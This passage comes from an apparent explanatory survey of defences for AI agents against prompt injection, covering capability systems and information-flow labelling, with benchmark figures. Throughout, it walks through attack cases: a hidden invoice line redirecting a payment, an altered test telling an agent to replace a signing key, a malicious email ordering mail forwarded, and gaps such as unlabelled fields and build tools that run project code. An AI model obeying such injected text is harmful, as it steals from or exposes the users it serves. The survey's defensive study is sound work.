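|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Injections made up most of the trials, so the overall figure of 91.6% doesn't show how poorly MiniMax did against malicious users. Without the wrapper, it revealed secrets in eight of the 11 malicious requests. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. That is expected if the wrapper works, because a model cannot repeat a secret it never receives. The result mainly shows that these attacks did not expose a hole in the implementation.

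The agents could also still do their work. Sonnet gave correct answers in 99.2% of the user-task trials with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax did so in 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Sonnet's improvement may be an artefact of the test, because without the wrapper it often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

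The researchers also adapted AgentDojo's four environments to TACIT and ran them with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. Only one attack counted as successful. The user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted the mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

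TACIT's utility varied more, though Odersky and colleagues call it comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks labels at run time. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of workspace tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

The problem of the plumber's invoice recurs in the banking environment, where the tool for reading files returns wrapped text but the tool for sending money takes the recipient as ordinary text. If only pure functions could process the invoice, the assistant could not copy the plumber's account number into a payment. However, the model's instructions for this test mention side effects inside those functions and advise putting "commits" where they should happen, so the adapted version probably allowed payments from inside the functions. An auxiliary model would then read the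 invoice and extract an account number, and an injected line might cause it to return the stranger's. None of the 144 banking attacks succeeded against either model, but the researchers used AgentDojo's attacks unchanged and designed none for this arrangement.

Two further benchmarks tested whether writing Scala makes agents less capable. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls on both airline and retail tasks. At most 7.9% of the programs needed a retry because of an error, and most of those needed only one or two. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearly typed results and the compiler's error messages. The customer-service tools printed in the paper list no capabilities, so this benchmark is better evidence about writing typed code than about working under tight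 restrictions.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools. The difference is five problems and could easily be due to chance.

### What the compiler cannot control

Safe code can still be wrong, since the compiler can't check whether the agent chose the contract the user meant. The agent could summarise the wrong one without breaking any rule. An injection in an ordinary file can also influence the agent, which may then do anything its capabilities permit.

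Odersky and colleagues also make no attempt to prevent leaks through timing. A pure function could take longer to run if a secret begins with one letter than with another, and the agent could learn something from the delay. Members of the team had already published machine-checked proofs for the type system on which capture checking is based, but there is still no proof that safe mode provides all the promised guarantees.

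The most practical limitation is that the Scala compiler can't control what an external program does once TACIT starts it. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and running them in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. One of their examples of a safe command is sbt, a tool for building Scala projects. But sbt runs code from the project it builds, so anyone who can alter the project may be able to run code outside TACIT's checks.

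### Limits on running programs

An operating system can restrict external programs because they need its help to open files or use the network. Capsicum, a capability system for Unix presented in 2010, is an important precedent. FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has included it since version 9.0. When a process (a running program) enters Capsicum's restricted mode, it loses the permissions it would normally have from the user's account. It keeps only its file descriptors, the references a Unix program receives when it opens a file or network connection. Flags on each descriptor determine which operations are allowed, such as reading but not writing. Another process can pass the restricted process more descriptors.

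With Capsicum, an assistant could give a document viewer a descriptor for the invoice, and the viewer could not open the user's other files. But Capsicum only controls access to files and connections, and doesn't interpret the data that passes through them. If a process holds an open connection to the bank, Capsicum cannot distinguish a payment to the plumber from one to a stranger.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents and their tools. It describes a library operating system, here an ordinary program that gives agents services such as processes, memory and permissions. Zhang designed it for agents that change after deployment, for example by loading a skill (a package of instructions and tools), writing a new tool, starting another agent or saving a copy of their state. These changes can let an agent request more actions, but they don't give it new access to existing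 resources. An agent that loads a skill for Git, a system that tracks changes to code, can request Git operations but still needs permission for the particular repository.

Agent libOS stores each agent's capabilities outside the model. Like AgentCap's tokens, they can expire or run out of uses. Some also require a person's approval. Before an operation runs, several conditions must hold at once:

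- The agent's process is active.
- It has a capability for the operation.
- The operation is within any limits set for the task.
- The policy permits it or a person has approved it.
- The agent has enough of its budget left.

A person's approval therefore cannot make up for a missing capability. If an operation would send data out, Agent libOS separately checks the data's labels.

These checks run in the code that accesses the resource, so an agent can't avoid them by reaching the same file through a different tool. Git is difficult to restrict because its options and configuration can start other programs, so permission to run it with any arguments is close to permission to run anything. Agent libOS instead offers a fixed set of Git operations and disables features that would run other code. It also records each external action before attempting it. If a crash leaves the result unknown,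 it does not repeat the action automatically, which prevents an agent from buying the same item twice after losing the seller's reply.

Zhang tested the permission checks on 33 scripted tasks. Agent libOS carried out 119 operations, none of them unauthorised, and did not wrongly refuse any. A simple tool wrapper without these checks carried out 29 operations on the same tasks, 20 of them unauthorised. When Zhang removed the rule that a new agent must receive narrower permissions than its parent, one unauthorised operation got through. The scripts fixed the agent's actions in advance, so the tests do not measure how often a real model would attempt those actions.

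Zhang also did 42 runs with a real model. Twelve covered practical work such as repairing code and issuing a refund through a web browser. In one of these, the customer's page contained an injected instruction. All 12 were safe and completed the task. The other 30 compared two ways of showing tools to the model, not security measures. Zhang did not run AgentDojo, so there is no direct comparison with TACIT or AgentCap on the same attacks.

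Agent libOS is an ordinary Python program, so it lacks the operating system's control over other software. If it lets an agent run a native program, that program can use the full authority of the account it runs under. Zhang recommends stronger isolation where this would be dangerous.

### Separate permissions for each coding agent

Permissions that suit a whole task can be too broad for one of the agents working on it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a developer who asks for a fix to a program's login code. An orchestrator agent has one agent run the tests and another edit the code. An attacker has altered a test so that its output includes an instruction to replace a signing key with the attacker's own. The editing agent needs permission to change the code, so a single policy for the whole task also lets the testing agent change the key.

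Their system, CapScope, gives each agent separate permissions. It runs in the harness, the program that operates the agent loop and executes tool calls:

1. Before any agent reads the project's files, a separate model call predicts the permissions that the task will need. It receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes the result as the upper limit for the whole task.
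3. When the orchestrator delegates work, it proposes permissions for the new agent. The harness grants only those within the limit.
4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

Permissions to read or write apply to particular directories or files, and CapScope works out a path's real location before checking it. Permissions to run commands specify how the command must begin. If an agent joins several commands, CapScope checks each one, so permission to run tests does not let an agent append a deletion command.

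In CapScope, the model names files as text, and the harness checks a protected table to see whether the agent may use them. CapScope calls the table's entries capabilities, but they differ from the references that a TACIT program holds. Bouras and colleagues point out that CapScope is not an object-capability system. An attacker can make the model write any file name, but doing so doesn't change the table.

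They tested it on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed injections in five locations, including a README file, comments in the code and the output of tests. Every run used the model qwen3.5-flash and the same division of work, and they repeated each combination three times, which gave 75 runs for each form of control:

| Control | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
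|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of prohibited actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of prohibited actions made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like normal project work. CapScope did much better than even the policy written for the task, although the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs. All three successful attacks came from AGENTS.md, a project instructions file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that attacks can still succeed if an agent's permissions are wider than its job requires, or if injected text influences the permissions that the orchestrator proposes for another agent.

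CapScope was also slower. Its mean time was more than twice that of the unrestricted agents, partly because five runs reached the 15-minute limit. The median was 208 seconds. Agents often repeated a blocked request, which used more model calls, and no person was available to stop them. Only two of the seven failed repairs happened because the original prediction omitted a permission the task needed. In another two, the testing agent proposed the correct edit, but it never reached the agent that could make it. The remaining three had working code at the end but ran out of time. The experiment used small projects and only one model, so it can't show how often such problems would arise in longer work.

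CapScope has the same problem with external commands as TACIT. In the login example, the attacker's altered test is code that runs when the testing agent starts the tests. If there is no sandbox, the attacker could use that code to replace the signing key without having to persuade a model. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that permitted commands can run untrusted project code and say that a sandbox is still necessary.

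CapScope also does little to keep data confidential. Search commands such as grep can read files outside an agent's permitted directories. Even when every read is permitted, an agent can copy what it has read into any file it is allowed to write to, because CapScope does not track where the data came from.

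## How is the origin of data tracked while an agent works?

CapScope's permissions apply to files and tools but don't restrict data once an agent has read it. Information-flow control adds rules about where the data may go, using confidentiality and integrity labels that follow the data through a program. Taint tracking is information-flow control done while the program runs, and every result inherits the labels of its inputs.

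### How labels combine

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, while Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. An agent writes a summary of both. Only Bob and Carol may read the summary, because Alice has no permission for one document and Dan has none for the other. With initials for names, the summary's readers are the people in both sets:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Now suppose the same sets list the people who could have written or altered each document. Anyone who could have changed either document could have influenced the summary, so its possible writers are the people in at least one set:

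{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Both calculations are examples of a join, written ⊔, which gives the label of data that comes from two sources. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both sources' labels. For the summary, the label {B} would also protect both documents, but it would needlessly exclude Carol. Labels form a lattice, an ordering by strictness in which any two labels have a join. This holds even when neither label is stricter than the other, as with {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}.

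Many systems use only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Data derived from both gets the join of the two labels, which is untrusted, because adding trusted text does not undo the influence of untrusted text. A payment order that combines the user's genuine request with a stranger's account number still sends the money to the stranger. Similarly, a document that combines secret and public information is secret.

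A system can track integrity and confidentiality together by giving each piece of data two labels. The plumber's invoice is untrusted, and the user and the plumber may read it. The user's bank balance is trusted, and the user and the bank may read it. A message based on both is untrusted, and only the user may read it.

### How FIDES tracks labels

Microsoft researchers built a system called FIDES that applies taint tracking to an agent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe its basic loop, which works as follows:

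1. The developer's instructions and the user's request start with the label trusted and public, unless someone chooses another.
2. When a tool returns a result, the result includes labels. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own. In an email, for example, the sender's address might be trusted if the mail server has authenticated it, while the body is untrusted.
3. The program sends the conversation to the model. It labels the model's response with the join of the labels on everything the model received.
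4. If the response proposes a tool call, the program compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy. It executes the call only if the policy permits it.
5. The tool's result receives the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read.

Agents differ most from ordinary programs in step 3. When a program adds two numbers, its code shows which inputs produced the result. A language model can rewrite, merge or ignore what it reads, and nothing in its output shows which words came from which source. Labels on separate passages therefore can't be matched to the model's output once the passages enter the conversation. TACIT avoids this by keeping classified text out of the conversation. FIDES can admit such text, but it then labels the whole conversation, and everything the model writes afterwards, with the combined restrictions of everything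 the conversation contains.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 4. The policy for consequential actions, such as making a payment, permits a call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy, for tools that send data to someone, requires every recipient to be a permitted reader (R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the data). An agent could send the summary above to Bob, but not to Bob and Dan.

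The confidentiality policy doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself. A hidden instruction could still make the agent send Bob a message he doesn't need, but it couldn't make the agent send Dan the summary. The policy for consequential actions, used alone, lets the agent send secret data if only trusted text influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended it. When both policies apply, any call to a tool that sends data must meet both conditions.

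### How one email can block an agent

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker has sent an email telling the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to the attacker's address. When the agent reads this email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted. If the model then proposes to forward the message, the policy for consequential actions stops the call.

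The policy also stops the agent from sending the summary to the manager, because the same email is in the conversation when the model proposes that call. This happens even if the email is harmless, since the label depends on where the email came from, not on what it contains. The label remains for the rest of the conversation, so the agent cannot later take unrelated consequential actions for the user. Researchers call this problem over-tainting, or label creep.

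### Keeping untrusted text out of the conversation

FIDES reduces over-tainting by storing untrusted text in variables that the model cannot read. This builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. If a user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack, the process is as follows:

1. The model proposes to read three emails.
2. The program stores their untrusted contents and gives the model only a name for them, such as `#read_emails_0`.
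3. The model proposes a Slack message to the colleague and gives that name as the message text.
4. The program replaces the name with the stored emails, checks the policy and sends the message.

The model chose the tool and recipient without seeing anything from the emails, so the call is trusted even though the message text is untrusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text. FIDES hides a field only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter, so the model can still see trusted fields such as an authenticated sender.

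If the user wants a summary rather than a copy of the text, FIDES lets the agent send a question and some variables to an isolated language model that has no tools. The program stores the answer in a new variable with the appropriate labels, and the agent can send the answer without reading it. An instruction in an email could still make the isolated model write a misleading or empty summary, but it could not change which tool the agent uses or who receives the message.

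### Answers that carry one bit

Sometimes the agent must learn something about the hidden text before it can choose its next step. For example, a user might ask it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. If the agent reads the emails, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy may block the agent from creating the event.

FIDES can instead query the isolated model about whether the emails contain a meeting request and restrict the answer to "true" or "false". It does this with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing text outside a specified format. The agent reads the answer and, if it is "true", has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool.

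A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. An attacker who controls an email might change the answer, for example by inventing a meeting, but the answer cannot contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label so that a policy can take this into account. They also order the types by how much information each can carry, from a Boolean (true or false) to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy could let an untrusted Boolean influence a calendar event while refusing untrusted free text.

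However, the label records the type of the answers but not their number. The join of two Boolean types is still Boolean, so an agent could ask 20 yes-or-no questions and learn up to 20 bits without changing the type. A policy that needs a firm limit on the attacker's influence would also have to count the answers.

Variables do not solve the problem of the plumber's invoice either. The agent could pass an extracted account number to the payment tool without reading it, but the policy would still have to allow payment to an untrusted recipient or block the plumber's payment along with the theft.

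### Tests of FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's user tasks with 36 attacker goals. They used an attack that tells the agent which tools to call, and compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, and its last four columns show utility without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
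|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With suitable policies, both agents stopped every attack in the suite. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The basic agent did better only in the travel environment, where many tools could run in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaked.

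With its policy checks on, FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected basic agent, about 50% compared with 84% in a simple average of the four environments. Part of this drop came from the variables, which GPT-4o often confused or failed to use. Even with policy checks off, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the basic agent's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The smaller gap with o1 suggests that some of the loss will shrink as models get better at using variables.

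The policy blocks some tasks however good the model is. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return for about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, but for only 5% of its workspace tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

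An agent that always hid untrusted text, and had no isolated model to query about that text, allowed no successful attacks even without policy checks. Its average utility with GPT-4o was 46.5%, slightly below FIDES's 50%. Some of its successes were lucky guesses or tasks where the correct response was to do nothing, so the figure probably overstates its usefulness.

The count of zero attacks also depends on which cases the researchers excluded. AgentDojo's automatic check recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies on, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after reading the logs. Across all the agents, the excluded cases included calls the policy had blocked, actions it allowed, and attacks that altered some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. A user might still object to attacks of the last kind if they distorted a summary.

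The experiment labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company that deploys an agent can't choose labels this way because it has no list of future attacks. The experiment also left out constrained answers because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them, so the results don't show how safe one-bit answers are.

An agent can follow the policy and still act badly. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but not the descriptions, which were in variables. Without checking the description, it decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

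### What the labels guarantee

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. It concerns what an outsider can learn from the data that a given sequence of steps produces. Let g be the combined effect of those steps on stored data. Take two possible starting states, d₁ and d₂, that contain the same public data but different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that the steps leave the same public data in both cases:

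if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

Here =ᴸ means that the two states agree on all public data. An agent that copies a confidential test result into a public calendar violates the property, because different results would produce different calendar entries.

Explicit secrecy is defined for a fixed sequence of steps, so it does not cover what someone can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose the agent reads a private medical test result and then adds an appointment to a public calendar, with a specialist if the result is positive and with a family doctor if it is negative. Neither entry contains any text from the result, and each sequence of steps satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who sees the calendar can work out the result, which makes this an implicit flow of information.

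A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out by requiring that the public outcome, including which steps the agent takes, not depend on the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because, in practice, an agent that had used any tool that might read secrets could no longer use any tool that might change public data. They chose explicit secrecy as a compromise, and note that TaintDroid, a system for detecting privacy leaks on phones, uses the same compromise.

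The guarantee also relies on a mathematical model that treats the language model as deterministic, leaves out side channels such as timing and the length of network packets, and assumes that the labels are correct. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although somebody might have shared it more widely.

### Removing unnecessary labels

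A model doesn't always use everything in its context. If an answer depends only on trusted documents, an untrusted web page that happened to be in the conversation need not make the answer untrusted. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to use this. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, it works as follows:

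1. The model answers the question with all the documents in its context.
2. The system removes the untrusted documents and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the trusted ones.
3. If the answer is nearly as likely as before, the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone.
4. The system returns the new answer with the label trusted. If the original answer was much less likely without the untrusted documents, it keeps that answer and the label untrusted.

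Step 2 uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of n tokens (the word fragments that a model produces), it is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to one token of the answer. The system accepts the smaller set of documents if perplexity rises by at most a chosen tolerance, λ. For example, if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5 with all the documents and 0.4 with only the trusted ones, perplexity would rise from 2 to 2.5. The system would accept the smaller set if λ were 0.5 or more.

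Testing every subset of documents would be impractical, because ten documents have 1,024 subsets. Siddiqui and colleagues group the documents by label instead, so two labels require only one test. With more labels, the search could miss a less strict label if adding documents sometimes makes the model's predictions worse. The answer would then have a stricter label than necessary.

They tested the method on artificial personal records, news articles and agent conversations. It found the exact label in at least 75% of cases on every dataset. For the agent conversations, they compared it with a method that used the label that the model itself reported. The tested method gave a less strict label than the comparison method in more than 85% of these cases. Costa and colleagues say FIDES could use this approach, but they did not include it.

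The new answer in step 3 is essential for security because the model writes it without the untrusted documents, so none of its words can come from them. If the system misjudges the documents' importance, the user may get a worse answer, but its label is still sound. This method requires at least one extra evaluation of the original answer and, when the label changes, a second answer.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, avoid the second answer by inspecting the model's internal computation. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they produce each new token. Xu and colleagues prove that small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention. But the amount of attention a piece of text receives doesn't reliably show how much it affected the output, because a model can attend strongly to text it doesn't use and only weakly to text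 that determines the output.

Sightline therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate that a model actually used an input. Xu and colleagues set its threshold so that it misses about 1% of the inputs that affect the output. They tested it with four open models on prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source software projects. At this setting, it removed the labels on between 44% and 66% of the inputs that had no effect. Only 12% to 14% of all inputs had no effect, so it removed the labels on roughly 5% to 9% of the total. It took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

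An error in Sightline is more dangerous than one in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues. Sightline removes a label from an answer that the model wrote with the untrusted text in view, so if it misses that text's influence, a tainted answer is labeled as trusted. Sightline's 1% rate is an average for calls that resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker can write text that does not resemble them, so the rate is not the chance that an attack will succeed.

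The experiments also revealed a weakness in simpler methods that remove one input at a time and check whether the original answer becomes less likely. If the same information appears in several places, removing one copy may change nothing. When the researchers added two more copies, the accuracy of one such method fell from at least 92.9 to between 54.0 and 68.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Siddiqui and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this problem because it removes all the untrusted documents together.

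### Asking a person less often

When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask the user to approve it instead of abandoning the task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code reads data without asking but requests approval for other tool calls. With labels, an agent needs to ask only when a call fails the policy.

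They argue that earlier tests made information-flow control look worse than it is, because researchers compared a protected agent that received no human help with an unprotected agent whose actions were never blocked. They instead count the approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and measure the share of tasks it completes with no more than a given number of approvals.

Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. In FIDES, the model isn't given the policy and may read a hidden email unnecessarily, which taints the conversation. Prudentia includes the policy in the tool descriptions and instructs the model to write a plan before it reads a hidden variable. The plan should explain why the model needs to read the variable and which tools it will use afterwards.

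Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email before the agent reads it instead of approving all ten actions. Prudentia has no equivalent for making secret data public, because Kolluri and colleagues think that decision depends too much on the situation.

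They tested four agents on AgentDojo without attacks. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, asks only when a call fails the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The gain over FIDES was larger with o4-mini. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with FIDES's 36.8, and it completed 73.2% of tasks compared with FIDES's 75.7%. Both models were old when the paper appeared, but the comparison is still useful because all four agents used the same models.

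On WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, injected instructions diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. Prudentia prevented every attack and needed no approvals. However, the users' tasks were unusually easy to protect because the agent had to comment on a post or upvote it, and it could do either without reading the untrusted text.

These counts don't measure how well people make the decisions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves the calls needed for a legitimate task and rejects those that come from an attack. People who see many requests may start approving them without reading them. Endorsement reduces the number of requests but makes each mistake more serious. If the user endorses the email with ten jobs and overlooks an eleventh that an attacker added, the agent can treat that one as trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues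 recommend showing the user the data's origin and labels but leave the design of the prompts to future work.

### Influence without matching text

FIDES's labels show which data could have influenced an action. Someone investigating a leak also wants to know which data did influence it. A simple way to check is to search the agent's tool calls for text from the suspect source, but Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three situations in which this can fail:

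- The agent paraphrases the source. In one example, a web page leads a research agent to include a patient's confidential details in a report, rewritten so that no sentence matches the original.
- The source changes what the agent does without supplying the content. A poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to an outside address before running any code. The address comes from the search result, but the body of the message contains only the user's own research.
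- The agent saves the information and uses it in a later session, when the original source is no longer in the log.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for these kinds of influence. It adds a unique marker to each source and searches later tool calls for that marker, for shared passages and for text with a similar meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text in a copy of the agent's history and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. To follow data between sessions, it saves the record of origin with the agent's stored notes.

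NeuroTaint's evaluation used 400 scenarios, in half of which a source was meant to influence a sensitive tool call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, while a baseline modelled on FIDES detected 108 and raised 106. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for the baseline.

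The baseline's misses don't show that FIDES would let nearly half of such attacks through, because the baseline looked for known paths from a source tool to a sensitive tool, whereas FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, labels the whole conversation. If the poisoned search result entered the conversation, FIDES's policy for consequential actions would stop the outgoing message, regardless of how the result had influenced the model. The baseline also raised no alerts on four of the 20 agent frameworks tested, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may be due to how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. Its false alarms are less surprising, because a system that tracks possible influence will flag many cases where none occurred.

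Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved text whose link to the source had become too faint to detect, usually because the agent had paraphrased it repeatedly or stored it for later. In the other three, the source changed the agent's decision but left little evidence in the tool call. Most of the false alarms came from text that was merely on the same topic as the source, or that the model could have written from general knowledge. An audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per run. NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has finished, so it can help explain a leak but cannot stop one.

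## How does a system check both the permission and the origin of the data?

A program at the tool boundary can check both the agent's permission to pay and the source of the account number before it executes a payment call. Each check stops payments that the other would let through.

### Four versions of the invoice payment

Suppose the permission check asks only whether the agent has permission to send money for this task. The origin check asks only whether the recipient's account number appears in the user's request or solely in the invoice file. That gives four cases:

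| Permission to pay | Support for the recipient | Permission check alone | Origin check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | User's request | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Yes | Only the file | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| No | User's request | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| No | Only the file | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The theft described at the start is in the second row, where only the origin check stops the money from going to the stranger.

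The third row covers requests that mention an account but don't call for a payment. The user might give the plumber's account number and ask whether last month's payment arrived, while a hidden line in the invoice tells the agent to pay again. The origin check accepts the number because it is in the user's request. But the task only requires permission to read, and an agent with only that permission can't follow the hidden instruction.

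Requiring both checks can only make the system refuse more requests, so it would still refuse to pay the plumber if the real account number appeared only in the invoice. The table also leaves out the amount. An attacker who kept the plumber's account number but added a zero to the bill would pass both checks.

### AgentCap's rule for protected arguments

AgentCap checks the origin of the data before it issues a token for a call. The developer lists the arguments that need protection, such as a payment's recipient or a password, and decides which sources to trust. The user's request and selected fields that the application controls count as trusted. Free text that the agent retrieves or receives from a tool counts as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that each source supplies and refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted content. It therefore accepts an account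 number that the user typed, even if an untrusted invoice repeats it.

Rules like this depend on recognising the same value in two places. *AGATE* (2026) describes another system that checks authorisation and provenance together, and identifies rewritten parameters and the legitimate reuse of content as difficulties for such checks. For example, if the user types an account number with spaces and the model removes them, a strict comparison would find no trusted source for the number.

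Matching a value to a trusted source also doesn't show why the model chose it. Suppose a trusted list of payees includes the plumber and a former landlord, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay the landlord. The landlord's account number is on the trusted list, so AgentCap's rule, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe it, would accept the payment.

*ToolFence* (2026) describes a system in which a program identifies where each call's arguments came from, and a language model uses that information to judge the call. The model is instructed to treat an origin in the user's request as strong support, and an origin in a tool's output as a reason to refuse a sensitive argument. The model could recognise a reformatted account number, but like any language model, it could also make mistakes.

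*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) instead proposes using the user's request to determine which source may supply each parameter, before any injected text can interfere. The system then compares those permitted sources with the actual ones. If the user asks to pay the invoice in a named file, the system might reasonably allow that file to supply the recipient. A payment to the plumber would then pass the check, but so would a payment to the stranger, whose number is in the same file.

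### AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with it | Loss of utility without attacks | Utility under attack, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points | 75.68%, 75.04% |
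| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points | 72.96%, 65.37% |

Each condition ran only once. The drops in attack success are too large to be chance, but the losses of utility without attacks involve very few tasks. On AgentDojo, they amount to three of the 97 tasks with GPT-4o and seven with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, they amount to six of the 51 attack-free cases with GPT-4o and three with GPT-5.4. A second run could change these utility figures noticeably.

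The policies also suited the tests well. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one for each AgentDojo environment from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, then froze it before the runs. None of the rules looks for particular attack text, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't have a complete list of future requests to work from. For InjecAgent, the researchers also used the benchmark's record of which tool is right for each task.

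The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o were of three kinds:

- Some attackers only wanted the agent to write something in its answer. This involves no harmful tool call, so a check at the tool boundary can't stop it.
- Some attacks changed an argument that the policy didn't protect.
- In others, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy had left unlabelled.

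Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao classify unprotected arguments and unlabelled fields as gaps in the policy, not failures of enforcement. The same gaps were probably present in the GPT-5.4 tests. Since AgentCap can't block attacks that only seek a written answer, GPT-5.4 must have resisted those by itself. The score of zero is therefore due to both the model and AgentCap, and attacks designed to find the gaps might succeed more often than the benchmarks' standard attacks.

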